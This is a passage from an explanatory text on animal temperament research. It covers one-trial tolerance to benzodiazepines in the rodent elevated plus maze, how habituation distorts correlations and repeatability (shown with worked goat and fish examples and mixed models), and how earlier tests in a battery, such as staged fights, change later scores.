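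A correlation of 0.48 is close to the average that Takola and colleagues found for novel object tests. It means that the scores on one day account for 23% of the variation on the other (0.48 squared), which leaves room both for a lasting difference between rats and for a large change in what drives their behaviour. The correlation alone therefore doesn't establish either, though a temperament study could report it as evidence of a stable trait.

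The drug results are better evidence of a change, since they don't depend on how the factors are rotated. But they are group averages, and a temperament study is about differences between individuals. If the rats that are most anxious in a strange maze are also the quickest to acquire a phobia of it, they could rank in much the same order on both days, even though the drug works on only one of those days.

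### A phobia, lost interest or a known refuge

A learned phobia is one explanation of one-trial tolerance. Another is that the rat has already seen the open arms and lost its motivation to explore them, which a drug that reduces fear can't restore. A third is that the rat remembers the layout of the maze, including where it is safe. The pharmacologist R. Frussa-Filho and his colleagues in São Paulo ran a series of experiments that help to distinguish between these explanations.

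*The phenomenon of one-trial tolerance to the anxiolytic effect of chlordiazepoxide* (1999) describes an experiment in which the closed arms were made unpleasant. Whenever a rat entered one during its first visit, a light and a blast of hot air came on and stayed on until it left. Chlordiazepoxide worked in these rats on the second visit, when the light and hot air were off, but had no effect on rats whose first visit had been ordinary. This fits the motivation account, because the rats exposed to the light and hot air had a reason to leave the closed arms, and their fear of the open ones was holding them back.

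On the second visit, undrugged rats that had met hot air in the closed arms spent the same share of their time on the open arms as undrugged rats that had not, and made about as many arm entries in total. The difference between the two groups was detectable only when the rats were given the drug.

In *One-trial tolerance to the effects of chlordiazepoxide in the elevated plus-maze* (2002), the group changed the first maze instead. Rats explored a maze with either four open arms or four closed arms, then went into an ordinary maze. If the drug fails because rats have learned to fear the open arms, it should fail after four open arms and work after four closed ones. Instead, it worked after the open maze and failed after the closed one. This also conflicts with the results for rats kept in a single arm.

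| First visit | Did chlordiazepoxide work on the second visit? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary maze | No |
| Kept on one open arm | No |
| Shut in one closed arm | Yes |
| Maze with four open arms | Yes |
| Maze with four closed arms | No |
| Ordinary maze with light and hot air in the closed arms | Yes |

Neither the learned phobia nor a loss of interest in the open arms can explain the results for the mazes with four identical arms. Rats from the maze with four closed arms had never been on an open arm, so they should still have been curious about one.

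Most of the table makes sense if the drug's effect depends on whether the rat has learned that the closed arms are a good place to stay. Rats that have explored an ordinary maze, or one with four closed arms, know of a refuge and may have little reason to leave it, with or without the drug. Rats from the maze with four open arms have not found one. Rats that met hot air in the closed arms, or were shut in one, may not see them as much of a refuge. But this account fails for the rats kept on one open arm, which had no experience of a closed arm and still did not respond to the drug. It also doesn't explain why ten-minute trials preserved the effect of diazepam, since a longer visit gives a rat more time to find a refuge. The phobia account explains both results. The laboratories also used different doses, 7.5 milligrams per kilogram in London and 5 in São Paulo, so some of the conflict between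 their results may come from differences in method.

The group then looked at memory more directly, in mice. Calzavara, Patti and colleagues (2005), in *Role of learning of open arm avoidance*, found that undrugged mice spent less time on the open arms on their second visit, and that chlordiazepoxide no longer increased that time. Cutting the first visit to one minute, or changing the light and noise in both trials, prevented the drop in open-arm time, but neither change restored the response to the drug. Scopolamine, a drug that impairs memory, affected neither the drop nor the loss of chlordiazepoxide's effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rats on a very large dose of chlordiazepoxide kept their response because they had forgotten the maze.

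The increase in avoidance and the loss of the drug's effect are therefore separate, at least in these mice. A researcher who adjusts a procedure until the average score stops changing between tests could miss the loss of the drug's effect. Shortening the first visit to one minute would have prevented the increase in avoidance, but the drug would still have lost its effect.

More avoidance does not necessarily mean more fear. In *Effects of test experience, closed-arm wall color, and illumination level on behavior*, mice that had already been through a series of tests spent less time on the open arms of the maze than inexperienced mice, but had less of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood afterwards. A mouse that stays in a closed arm because it is frightened would get the same open-arm score as one that stays there because it has lost interest in exploring.

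Benzodiazepines also still affect experienced rats in other ways. On a second visit, the benzodiazepine midazolam still lowers their corticosterone and reduces risk assessment, in which a rat stretches out of a closed arm to look around without fully leaving it. After a single visit, then, open-arm exploration mostly stops working as a measure of these drugs' effect, even though the rats still respond to them.

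### Mice and the zero maze

The undrugged rats in London kept almost the same average from trial to trial, but many mice did not. Tucker and McCabe (2017), in *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent*, tested 90 mice of a common laboratory strain in the plus maze five times each. Among those tested daily, open-arm time fell from about 22% on the first trial to 7% on the fifth. The fall was similar with a week between trials, from about 20% to 7%. The mice also covered about a third less distance after the first trial, so part of the change was a general loss of interest in moving around.

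Tucker and McCabe tested another 78 mice in the elevated zero maze, a raised ring with two walled quarters and two open ones. The ring has no central square or dead ends, so a mouse that keeps moving in one direction has to cross the open quarters. Mice tested daily spent about 40% of the first trial in the open and still spent about 33% of the fifth there, the first trial with a significant drop. In mice tested weekly, time in the open first fell significantly on the fourth trial.

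This makes the zero maze look like the better choice for repeated testing, and Tucker and McCabe recommend it with reservations. They did not give the mice drugs, so they don't know whether a benzodiazepine would still have had an effect on the second trial. They also note that mice already spend so much time in the open that the zero maze may be less sensitive to drugs that reduce anxiety. If mice cross the open quarters mainly to get to the other side, their scores could also stay stable because walking around a ring remains the same activity however familiar the ring becomes. The stability may also depend on the set-up. In an earlier experiment, males of the same strain scored significantly lower after 24 hours, but their maze had transparent walls and dim light, and they spent only about 15% of the first trial in the open.

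Not all rats behave like those tested in London. Schrader, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Repeated elevated plus maze trials as a measure*, gave eight rats 13 trials of 15 minutes each, two per week. Open-arm time did not change significantly from the first trial to the second. Over the whole series it tended to rise by about 12 or 13 seconds per trial, the opposite of what happened in the mice. The rise was uneven, and only trials 8 and 10 differed significantly from the first. Overall movement stayed fairly stable.

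The species is only one possible reason for the difference. Schrader and colleagues also kept their rats slightly hungry to encourage exploration and left them in the maze for 15 minutes, three times as long as usual. If a learned fear of the open arms fades during long visits, as the experiment with ten-minute trials suggested, then trials this long should produce the kind of gradual rise they saw. But they tested no drugged rats, so their results can't show whether the meaning of the score changed along the way.

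In these studies, the average stayed level in the London rats, fell in the mice and rose slowly in the hungry rats. None of these patterns reliably shows whether the second test measures something different. Chlordiazepoxide lost its effect in rats whose average stayed level and in mice whose average fell. It also lost its effect in mice whose average would have fallen if the researchers had not shortened the first visit.

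### A longer gap and a different room

The researchers in Mannheim waited longer and moved the maze to try to restore the conditions of the first visit. The correlation of 0.48 comes from their pilot study, in which they tested 36 undrugged rats twice, 14 days apart. Half the rats had their second test in the same room and half in a different one. Open-arm time fell significantly in both groups. The correlation was similar, at 0.44, for the rats that returned to the same room, so the rats partly kept their ranking relative to each other while the average fell.

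They then extended the gap to 28 days. Twenty rats returned to the same room and twenty went to a new one, and half of each group received midazolam before the second visit. The undrugged rats' open-arm time no longer fell significantly in either room. Midazolam still had no detectable effect in the same room, but in the new room the rats on midazolam spent more time on the open arms than on their first visit and looked down over the edges more often.

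The researchers concluded that a 28-day gap and a change of room together make the maze usable again. The gap does seem to restore the average, and Tucker and McCabe cite a later experiment with rats that found the same. The evidence that the new room restores the drug's effect is weaker. The rats on midazolam differed from their own first visit with only borderline statistical significance. Their open-arm time did not rise significantly more than that of the undrugged rats in the same room, although their looking over the edge did. With only ten rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in the old room, and the difference in the new room could have been due to chance.

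Even so, laboratories have adopted similar rules. The University of Queensland's *Elevated Plus Maze Test for Rodents* allows researchers to retest an animal after at least three weeks if they move the maze to a new room. Three weeks falls between the 14-day interval that failed in Mannheim and the 28-day interval that seemed to work.

The drug can also keep its effect at short intervals. Améndola, Ratuski and Weary (2019), in *Variation in the onset of CO2-induced anxiety in female Sprague Dawley rats*, gave six rats two visits to the maze before the real test, reasoning that behaviour changes between the first and second visits but not much after that. Midazolam still raised their time on the open arms from 13 to 23 seconds out of 300. However, the study was very small, the rats were old and unusually accustomed to handling, and the number of visits to the open arms did not change significantly.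 The result is little more than a reason to be careful about treating one-trial tolerance as a universal rule.

The most awkward result from Mannheim for the study of temperament is that rats' scores repeated well under conditions in which midazolam had no detectable effect. The ten undrugged rats that went back to the same room after 28 days had no significant change in their average, and the correlation between their two open-arm times was 0.86. That is excellent repeatability by the usual standards, although with so few rats the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. In the new room, where the drug may have worked again, the correlation among undrugged rats was lower, at 0.60. The difference between the correlations could easily be chance, but these results give no sign that scores repeat best when the test still responds to the drug as it did at first.

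Scores from repeated visits can still say something useful about individual animals. For *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety*,

 researchers gave rats and mice the plus maze, the open field and a test with a light and a dark compartment, each three times, and combined the results into summary scores. Scores from single tests did not correlate consistently with one another, but the summary scores did, and they better predicted how the animals behaved later in more threatening surroundings. As *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety* argues, a single test mostly picks up a passing state. But a summary score adds an animal's first visit to the maze to its second and third, so it can predict later behaviour well without showing that all three visits measured the same kind of anxiety.

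## What a correlation between two tests shows about a stable trait

Researchers who test the same animals twice usually report either the correlation between the two sets of scores or the repeatability, and tend to treat a high value as evidence of a stable trait. But learning from the first test affects the two statistics differently. Both can also be high when the animals have no lasting differences in temperament, and low when they do.

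A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It equals 1 if, for example, every animal's second score is 15 points lower than its first, or half its first. Repeatability is stricter, because it counts any difference between an animal's two scores as variation within that animal.

### Four goats, tested twice

Suppose four goats take 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds to approach a traffic cone, and a researcher repeats the test a week later. Here are three possible results:

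| Second test | Goat A | Goat B | Goat C | Goat D | Correlation | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goat is 15 seconds faster | 5 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Every goat takes half as long | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The goats lose their order | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 0 | below 0 |

When every goat is 15 seconds faster, V_within is 112.5 (half of 15 squared). The goats' averages over the two tests have a variance of 667, which still includes some within-goat variation because each average uses only two scores. Subtracting half of V_within to remove it gives a V_between of about 610, so R is 610 / (610 + 112.5), or 0.84.

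When every goat takes half as long, goat A is 10 seconds faster and goat D is 40 seconds faster. Each goat's scores now differ more between tests, the goats differ less from one another, and R drops to 0.33. Yet the first scores still predict the second ones perfectly. Habituation can easily produce this pattern, because a repeated stimulus often weakens the response by a similar proportion each time. An R of 0.33 is close to the average of 0.37 in Bell and colleagues' large survey of published estimates. A typical repeatability could therefore come from animals that behave erratically, or from animals that keep exactly the same rank order while they habituate.

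The third result, a correlation of zero, has two possible explanations. The goats may have no stable trait, and perhaps goat D's first score of 80 seconds, which fell to 20 in the second test, was an accident. Or the goats may really differ in their response to novelty, and the second test may not have measured the difference because the cone was no longer new. A third test with an object quite unlike the cone would help. If the latencies were near 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds again, the trait was stable and repeating the cone had kept it from showing in the second test.

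### When experience looks like temperament

Prior exposure can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose four goats have identical temperaments, but two grew up beside roadworks and have seen plenty of cones. In the first test, those two approach a cone after 20 seconds and the other two after 80. A week later all four are a quarter faster, with times of 15, 15, 60 and 60 seconds. The correlation between the tests is 1 and the repeatability is 0.89, although the goats differ only in their prior exposure.

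A third or fourth test would not necessarily expose the error, because each new test would seem to add evidence for a trait until the inexperienced goats caught up. A researcher who knew about the roadworks could compare goats with the same background and would find no differences. The great tits in Finland are a less extreme example, since their repeatability fell once Kluen and colleagues took earlier captivity into account.

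The experienced goats may really be bolder. Temperament means differences that persist, whatever their cause, so a lasting effect of upbringing would count if growing up beside a road made the goats calmer about new things in general. It would not count if they have only learned about cones. The researcher could test this by presenting something that none of the four has met, such as an umbrella. If the experienced goats are still quicker, their history has changed their temperament, but if all four now hesitate equally, the cone test measured knowledge of cones.

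### Giving each animal its own starting level and rate of change

Researchers can separate some of these patterns with a mixed model. In words, an animal's score is the group's average starting level, plus the animal's own departure from that level, plus a change with each test that is partly common to the group and partly the animal's own, plus whatever remains. In symbols:

y_it = a + u_i + (b + v_i)t + e_it

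Here y_it is the score of animal i in test t, where t is 0 for the first test, 1 for the second and so on. The group starts at a and changes by b per test, which is the trial effect. Animal i starts u_i above or below the group and changes by v_i more or less than the group. The last term, e_it, is the unexplained remainder. The model is "mixed" because a and b are the same for all animals, while u_i and v_i vary between them.

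For the goats that take half as long the second time, the average first score (a) is 50 seconds and the average change (b) is −25 seconds. Goat D starts 30 seconds above average and speeds up by 15 seconds more than average, so its second score is 50 + 30 − 25 − 15 = 40 seconds. Goat A starts 30 seconds below average and speeds up by 15 seconds less than average, so its second score is 50 − 30 − 25 + 15 = 10 seconds.

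If all the animals change at the same rate, every v_i is zero and the model gives an adjusted repeatability:

R_adjusted = V_u / (V_u + V_e)

V_u is the variance of the animals' starting levels and V_e is the variance of the remainder. Neither includes the change shared by all the animals, so that change no longer counts as inconsistency. For the goats that all became 15 seconds faster, adjustment raises R from 0.84 to 1. For the goats that took half as long, it raises R from 0.33 to only 0.80, because the common change of 25 seconds is larger than goat A's actual change and smaller than goat D's.

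Goat D's latency fell by four times as many seconds as goat A's. However, halving a latency subtracts the same amount from its logarithm, whatever the latency was. A researcher who analyses the logarithms would find that all four goats changed equally, and would get an adjusted R of 1. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that some animals habituate faster than others can depend on the scale the researcher uses.

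When the rates differ, repeatability varies from test to test. The variance between animals at test t is V_u + 2tC + t²V_v, where V_v is the variance of the rates and C is the covariance between starting level and rate. A negative C means that animals with high first scores drop fastest, so the group converges. If the goats that took half as long also had a remainder variance of 50, their repeatability would be 0.93 at the first test and 0.77 at the second, only because they had become more alike. With a positive C, the animals would grow further apart and repeatability would rise.

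### What happens when researchers ignore change over time

Biro and Stamps (2015), in *Using repeatability to study physiological and behavioural traits*, use simulated data to show how much the trial effect can lower unadjusted repeatability. They held the differences between individuals and the random noise constant, and varied only how steeply the whole group changed. Unadjusted repeatability was 0.9 with no shared change, 0.77 with a moderate change, and 0.45 with a change twice as steep. Adjusted repeatability was 0.9 in all three cases.

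In another simulation, individuals changed at clearly different rates. Unadjusted repeatability was 0.5 and adjusted repeatability was 0.75, while repeatability calculated for a single moment rose from 0.7 at the first observation to 0.96 at the fifteenth. Biro and Stamps argue that none of these numbers properly measures how well the differences between individuals lasted, and admit they have no replacement. They suggest reporting the range of values over the whole period, which at least shows whether the differences grew or shrank.

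Biro and Stamps looked at 41 studies, published from 2011 to 2014 in three leading animal behaviour journals, that used repeatability to judge consistency over time. Only 39% tested whether the group's average behaviour had changed over time, and 15% tested whether individuals had changed differently. Some researchers leave these changes out of their analysis on purpose, to get a conservative estimate of repeatability. Biro and Stamps accept that this approach may be enough to show that repeatability is above zero, but it gives a poor estimate of how large repeatability is.

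They are right that unadjusted repeatability is a poor measure of rank-order stability in animals that habituate. It is still useful when the actual score matters. If a breeder rejects every goat that takes more than 30 seconds to approach a cone, goat C fails the first test at 60 seconds and just passes the second at 30. The shared change is a problem for the breeder, and an adjusted repeatability of 1 would not show it.

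Adjustment can also lower repeatability, depending on what the researcher adjusts for. Trial number varies within each animal, so adjusting for it removes variation from V_within and usually raises R. Sex, age and rearing history differ between animals, so adjusting for them removes variation from V_between and often lowers R. Two adjusted values are therefore comparable only if their models contain similar terms. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, adjusting for ecological and other factors raised repeatability in the control condition from 0.43 to 0.48.

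Two tests per animal, the usual design, are too few to fit the full model. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so with two scores a researcher can't tell an animal that habituates quickly from one that happened to score low the second time. More tests help, but according to calculations cited by Biro and Stamps, reliably detecting that animals habituate at different rates can take nearly 1,000 observations in total. Even if scores don't change over time, a reasonably precise estimate of a repeatability of 0.4 takes about 100 animals tested five times each, or 250 tested twice. Biro and Stamps estimate that the average study in the survey by Bell and colleagues had about a fifth of the data it needed.

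### What the adjustment leaves in

A trial effect is a single number for everything that changed between two tests, so it can't separate habituation from a period effect when all the animals were tested on the same dates. It also doesn't remove differences in the animals' histories. For the four goats with identical temperaments, adjusting for trial raises repeatability from 0.89 to 0.96, which makes the false trait look more convincing. If a different motive drives behaviour in the second test, as seems to happen on the second visit to the plus maze, the model still treats both scores as measurements of the same thing.

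*Bridging human and animal personality* shows both the value and the limits of adjustment. In the study, 80 male piglets were tested at about six weeks of age and again 14 days later. Repeatability was effectively zero in the open field test and 0.253 in the novel object test, and the time point explained 23.7% of the variation in open field behaviour. The researchers had moved the open field arena and changed its wall panels to make it look unfamiliar.

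The piglets may have differed consistently despite a repeatability of zero, because the index did not allow for the change they shared. When each animal is tested twice and the scores are only noise, about half of the variation lies between the animals' averages. Here the proportion was about 49%, leaving 51% within piglets. If the shared change accounts for 24 of those 51 percentage points, 27 remain, and the adjusted repeatability is about (49 − 27) / (49 + 27), or 0.29. This rough calculation treats a combined score for several behaviours as a single measurement, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the piglets could have kept much of their rank order in the open field while their behaviour as a group changed.

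The study applied a stricter standard and assigned movement, calls and jumping in the open field to an "unknown" category instead of a personality trait, because they were not repeatable. This caution was sensible, but the low repeatability may have come largely from a change that most of the piglets shared.

It is also unclear what changed, but familiarity with being alone in an arena is a likelier explanation than growth. Although piglets grow a lot in two weeks, their behaviour in the study's other four tests, which took place within a few days of the open field, changed much less. For growth alone to explain this, it would have to affect behaviour in the open field far more than in the other tests.

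The study's most repeatable test was a new one that measured sensitivity to reward. Each piglet met a ball containing chocolate raisins and salty sticks while an experimenter briefly waved a plastic bag. The researchers had let the piglets play with the ball beforehand. Repeatability was 0.433 in a separate group of pigs, 19 of which took the test twice. A test that relies on a familiar treat loses less novelty when repeated. This may partly explain why it was more repeatable than the open field test, although the arena and the bag were meant to be unsettling.

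### Ten observations or the first one?

Peter Biro's advice to observe each animal at least ten times came from a model of this kind. The activity of his damselfish was repeatable only once they knew the tank. Edwards and colleagues report a similar change, after three or four observations, in how the fish responded to a simulated attack. A fish's boldness before the change did not predict its boldness afterwards. With ten observations, a researcher can see when the change happens and avoid averaging scores from before and after it.

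The objection that the early and late trials measured different traits relies on Réale and colleagues' definitions, under which a test of exploration needs a new situation, while tests of activity and boldness need a familiar one. These definitions largely settle the dispute, because each trait requires a different procedure.

Biro's advice is good for measuring activity, because a researcher who tested each fish only twice, on its first day, would probably conclude that activity is not a trait.

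For exploration, following the same advice would mean discarding the relevant data. By the tenth trial the tank is familiar, and statistical adjustment can't change that. The low repeatability of the early trials doesn't show that exploration is unstable, since the tank was less new on each trial and some fish may have adjusted to it faster than others. A better test would put each fish in several different tanks, well spaced in time. Edwards and colleagues also cite an experiment in which birds' exploration of an unfamiliar place in captivity predicted how they explored in the wild. That would be unlikely if the first response to an unfamiliar place were mostly noise.

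Boldness is harder to test, because the fish should be familiar with the tank but not with the threat. Biro trained some of the damselfish to retreat to a shelter when attacked, and then repeated the attacks for a week. Edwards and colleagues point out that fish may habituate to an attack that never harms them. The obvious compromise is to let the fish settle in the tank without any attacks, and then use only a few attacks, spaced far apart. This gives up most of the ten observations of boldness, but the fish should habituate less, which makes each attack a better test.

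Ten observations may still be too few to estimate each animal's starting level and rate accurately. Edwards and colleagues cite calculations that this takes at least 40 animals and 1,000 observations, which for 40 animals means 25 tests each.

Biro responded in *On the use of rapid assays in personality research* (2013), but the most useful further evidence comes from *On the validity of a single (boldness) assay in personality research* (2013), which he published with Christa Beckmann. Beckmann and Biro gave damselfish of two species a common test of boldness, in which a fish leaves a container and enters an unfamiliar place. They then observed the same fish repeatedly in their home tanks, recording how active they were and how long they stayed in a shelter after a disturbance.

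The fish were highly consistent in their home tanks, but their emergence times did not correlate with anything they did there. This was true of the first, second and third home-tank observations taken separately, and of average scores from mixed models in which each fish had its own rate of habituating to the disturbance and settling into the tank. Beckmann and Biro concluded that researchers should not use a single emergence test to measure general boldness, and questioned using any single test in personality research.

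The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less certain, because a correlation of zero can mean that the single test was unreliable or that it measured something else. Noise weakens a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If emergence and home-tank behaviour reflected exactly the same trait, and the reliabilities were 0.4 for one emergence test and 0.9 for the home-tank average, the observed correlation should be about √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.6. Ordinary noise would not reduce that to zero, so a correlation near zero means that either a single emergence time is almost pure chance, or a damselfish's willingness to enter a strange place has little to do with how it behaves at home.

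Edwards and colleagues would expect the second explanation, since responding to a strange place involves exploration and responding to a disturbance at home involves boldness. Testing emergence several times, into a different place each time, would distinguish the two explanations. If the fish kept the same rank order across tests, the single test was a noisy measure of a real trait that was wrongly called general boldness. If the order changed, Beckmann and Biro's wider warning would also hold.

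### Do some animals habituate faster than others?

Much of this depends on whether v_i, an animal's own rate of change, differs between animals. If it doesn't, adjusting for trial accounts for habituation fairly well. If it does, the first and fifth tests can correctly rank the same animals in different orders.

The usual check is to fit a series of models and see whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. *Habituation and individual variation in the endocrine stress response*, a study of guppies tested four times, describes three such models. The simplest has no individual differences, the next gives each fish its own average level, and the last also gives each fish its own rate of habituation.

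Martin and Réale (2008), in *Temperament, risk assessment and habituation to novelty in eastern chipmunks, Tamias striatus*, found no such variation in rate. The details here come from an earlier version of the study, Martin's 2006 master's thesis, *Temperament et syndromes comportementaux dans une population sauvage de tamias rayés*. Martin caught 24 wild chipmunks near their burrows in a Quebec forest and put them on a portable hole-board for five minutes, with at least ten days between tests. He also held chipmunks in a cloth bag for a minute, an average of about six times each, and recorded how long they kept still.

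The chipmunks walked, climbed and dipped their heads less with each test on the hole-board, and spent less time keeping still with each test in the bag. Differences between individuals accounted for 43% of the variation in activity and exploration, and 24% of the variation in keeping still. The model included both test number and date, so Martin could partly separate habituation from the effect of season. Activity dropped steeply with test number but showed no trend with date.

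Allowing each chipmunk its own rate of habituation did not improve the model. For activity, the test statistic was below 0.01 and the estimated variation in rates was practically zero, which is stronger evidence against such variation than a result that narrowly misses significance. Martin concluded that differences in learning did not explain the differences in temperament, and that the chipmunks kept a constant ranking. But most of them had only a few tests on the hole-board, and a model with so little data can easily estimate zero variation when animals do differ. The ranking was also constant only in the model's predictions. The model left 57% of the variation in activity unexplained, so the chipmunks' actual order must have changed a good deal from one test to the next.

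The result was different in male sticklebacks. In *Individual variation in habituation*, Bell and Peeke (2012) placed a glass tube in a male's aquarium. The tube held live shrimp, a rival male or a female ready to spawn. They counted how often the fish bit at the tube each minute, and also counted the zigzag dances males use to court females. They watched the fish for 10 minutes with the shrimp and for 20 minutes with the rival or the female.

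Average biting at the shrimp started at 30 bites a minute and soon fell sharply, and the 68 fish did not detectably differ in how fast it fell. Average biting at the rival rose to 63 bites a minute in the sixth minute and then declined gradually, which fits sensitization followed by habituation. The 31 males that met a rival differed in how their biting changed, and the 24 males that met a female differed in how both their biting and their courtship changed. The males that courted most also reduced their courtship fastest, though Bell and Peeke are cautious about this because the sample was small.

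They may have found differences where Martin did not because they had more data, with 20 counts for each of 31 males (620 observations). But the shrimp test had 680 observations and showed no differences, so the stimulus seems to matter too. The shrimp result may have a technical explanation. Biting had nearly stopped by the fifth minute, so differences in the first few minutes would have had little effect on a straight line fitted to all ten.

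The two studies also measured different things. Martin followed chipmunks over weeks, with time to recover between tests, while Bell and Peeke observed sticklebacks for minutes, in one continuous encounter with each stimulus. A male stickleback whose biting increased over 20 minutes may have been slow to habituate or especially prone to sensitization, and a single slope combines the two. A researcher who retests animals every two weeks needs to know how much the animals retain from the first session, and the slope within a session does not measure that.

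A study of great tits comes closer to ordinary temperament testing. Dingemanse, Bouwman and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in personality and behavioural plasticity across four populations*, repeated an exploration test with birds from four populations and found that individuals differed in how their behaviour changed. The birds also explored faster when the interval between tests was shorter, as expected if they remembered the room. But Dingemanse and colleagues called for experiments to confirm that habituation, rather than some hidden biological factor, caused the individual differences. For example, a bird that had recovered from an illness between tests might speed up more than the others without having learned more about the room. Randomly assigning birds to short and long intervals would help, because an effect of memory should fade with time.

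There is better evidence that rates of habituation can differ for lasting reasons. Bell and Peeke cite a survey of inbred laboratory strains in which the decline of activity in an open field depended partly on inheritance, and an experiment in which rats from complex surroundings habituated to novelty faster than rats from simpler ones. Researchers can average over many similar animals in a strain or rearing group, which removes most of the noise that makes individual rates hard to estimate. But strains and rearing groups usually differ more from one another than members of one herd do, so these results don't show how much individual rates vary in a typical study.

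Whether bolder animals habituate faster can depend on which behaviour is measured. In *Learning speed is affected by personality and reproductive investment in a songbird*, researchers repeatedly played recorded song to birds whose exploration they had already measured. Fast explorers showed little or no habituation in how much they flew and hopped around the loudspeaker, but they habituated more than slow explorers in how often they sang over the recording. Exploration had no clear link to habituation in how close the birds came to the loudspeaker. A researcher who had scored only one of these behaviours could have concluded that fast explorers learn slowly, that they learn quickly, or that exploration makes no difference.

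These studies mostly estimate one rate of habituation per animal from a single series of tests. Like a single latency, that rate may describe the animal or just the week of testing. Showing that rate of habituation is a stable trait would take a second series with the same animals. Animals generally habituate faster the second time, so the second series would need a stimulus different enough that they had learned nothing about it from the first.

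## How one test in a battery changes the results of the next

Switching to a different kind of test avoids habituation to a particular object, but the earlier test can still affect the later one. Most studies of how traits go together use a test battery, a set of different tests given to the same individuals. A researcher might measure aggression, activity and the response to a novel object in 40 fish, and then check whether the aggressive fish are also the active ones. Biologists call a link between individuals' behaviour in different situations a behavioural syndrome. In *Randomized or fixed order for studies of behavioral syndromes?* (2012), Alison Bell, who led the large survey of repeatability, looked at 25 then-recent studies of such links. The average battery had 3.6 tests, and most studies left a day or less between tests.

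### Stress, handling and familiar surroundings

A frightened animal can stay tense long after the researcher has put it back in its cage. How long depends on what frightened it. Bell cites evidence that stress hormones stay high for longer after an encounter with a predator than after one with a member of the same species.

But normal hormone levels don't prove that an animal has recovered from a test. In *Effects of test experience, closed-arm wall color, and illumination level on behavior*, the 16 mice that had been through health checks, a light/dark test (a box with a bright half and a dark half) and an open field test avoided the open arms of the maze more than inexperienced mice did. The open field test took place two to four days before the maze. A separate comparison of 16 mice found no difference in resting corticosterone between experienced and inexperienced animals two days after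 the open field. The effect on behaviour looked much the same after four days as after two, though with so few mice per day the experiment could have missed a gradual recovery.

Some of what the experienced mice had learned may have been about the experimenter. A man ran the maze test and picked up every mouse by the tail. The experienced mice had met him before, but the others had only had a female technician looking after their cages. According to *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, a review of what makes rodent results vary, the scent of a man raises a mouse's corticosterone about as much as a three-minute forced swim. This could explain why the inexperienced mice had more corticosterone after the maze. It might even explain their behaviour, if they ran onto the open arms in something like panic. However, repeated handling made rodents explore the open arms more in earlier studies, so familiarity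 with being picked up should have made the experienced mice explore them more than the inexperienced mice did.

Handling affects other tests too. Mice handled gently for two weeks floated less in a forced swim test than mice handled roughly. Rats that knew the experimenter behaved more consistently in the plus maze than rats that did not. Every test in a battery exposes the animals to the experimenter again, so they may become more consistent during the battery for reasons unrelated to their temperament.

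One animal's test can even affect another animal's score. *Behavior Testing in Rodents* describes a pain test in which the first mouse tested from each cage tended to take longer to pull its tail away than the cagemates tested after it. If a researcher always starts with the easiest mouse to catch, the same mouse could seem less sensitive to pain every time.

Animals also learn about the apparatus, and most laboratory tests share features such as bright light, bare walls and a trip from the home cage. A mouse that has come back safely from one strange box may be less worried by the next. Such memories can last, since a single visit to the plus maze still affected rats' response to a drug two weeks later. But the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Mice of one strain explored the maze's open arms more when they came straight from a hole-board, while mice of another strain explored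 them less after repeated handling and exposure to an open field.

### Winning and losing

Fights can have especially long-lasting effects. Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience* and found that winners are generally more likely to win their next fight and losers less likely, because the result changes how well an animal expects to do.

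To test whether winning or losing a fight changes an animal's later behavior, researchers assign the experience themselves, for example by choosing an opponent that is almost certain to win or lose. If they simply compared winners with losers, the winners might just be stronger. Hsu and Wolf, in *The winner and loser effect*, gave each of their fish two randomly selected fighting experiences, about 48 and 24 hours before the observed contest. Fish that had lost were less likely to start a confrontation.

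The effect of a previous fight lasts much longer in some species than in others. Pumpkinseed sunfish that have won a fight still have an advantage 15 minutes later, but not after an hour. Male broad-horned flour beetles take about four days to get over a defeat. The longest effect here comes from *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, in which fish that had lost a fight a month earlier still took longer to threaten or attack an opponent than fish that had won. The delay was about four fifths as large as after a loss the day before. But a loss a month earlier had no detectable effect on how long escalated fights lasted.

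Bold trout that lost a fight became slower to approach a novel object, which suggests that an aggression test can affect other kinds of test in a battery as well as later fights. A 24-hour gap between an aggression test and a novelty test may be long enough for some species and far too short for others.

### A correlation that the fight created

Suppose a researcher stages a fight for each of four fish, counts how often it bites, and an hour later measures how far it swims in ten minutes. In undisturbed fish, biting and swimming are unrelated. But the fish that bite more win their fights, and losing makes a fish swim 20 metres less for the rest of the day:

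| | Fish A | Fish B | Fish C | Fish D | Correlation with bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bites | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | |
| Result of the fight | Lost | Lost | Won | Won | |
| Metres swum if undisturbed | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Metres swum an hour after the fight | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.63 |

A correlation as high as 0.63 might lead the researcher to conclude that aggressive fish are naturally more active. If the researcher repeated the battery a month later, the same fish would probably lose and swim less again, so the false link would seem to replicate.

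The fight creates this link because its result depends on aggression. If the researcher instead chose opponents so that B and C lost, and the fish bit as often as before, the four fish would swim 60, 20, 20 and 60 metres. The correlation would be zero, even though losing affected the fish just as strongly. Making all four fish lose would also remove the false link, if losing affected them all equally.

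### A correlation that the fight hid

Animals probably differ in how they take defeat. Suppose now that aggressive fish really are more active. All four lose, but A and D swim as far as before, while B and C swim 30 metres less:

| | Fish A | Fish B | Fish C | Fish D | Correlation with bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bites | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | |
| Metres swum if undisturbed | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 1 |
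| Metres swum an hour after losing | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0.60 |

When sensitivity to defeat has nothing to do with aggression or usual activity, as here, it weakens the correlation just as noise does:

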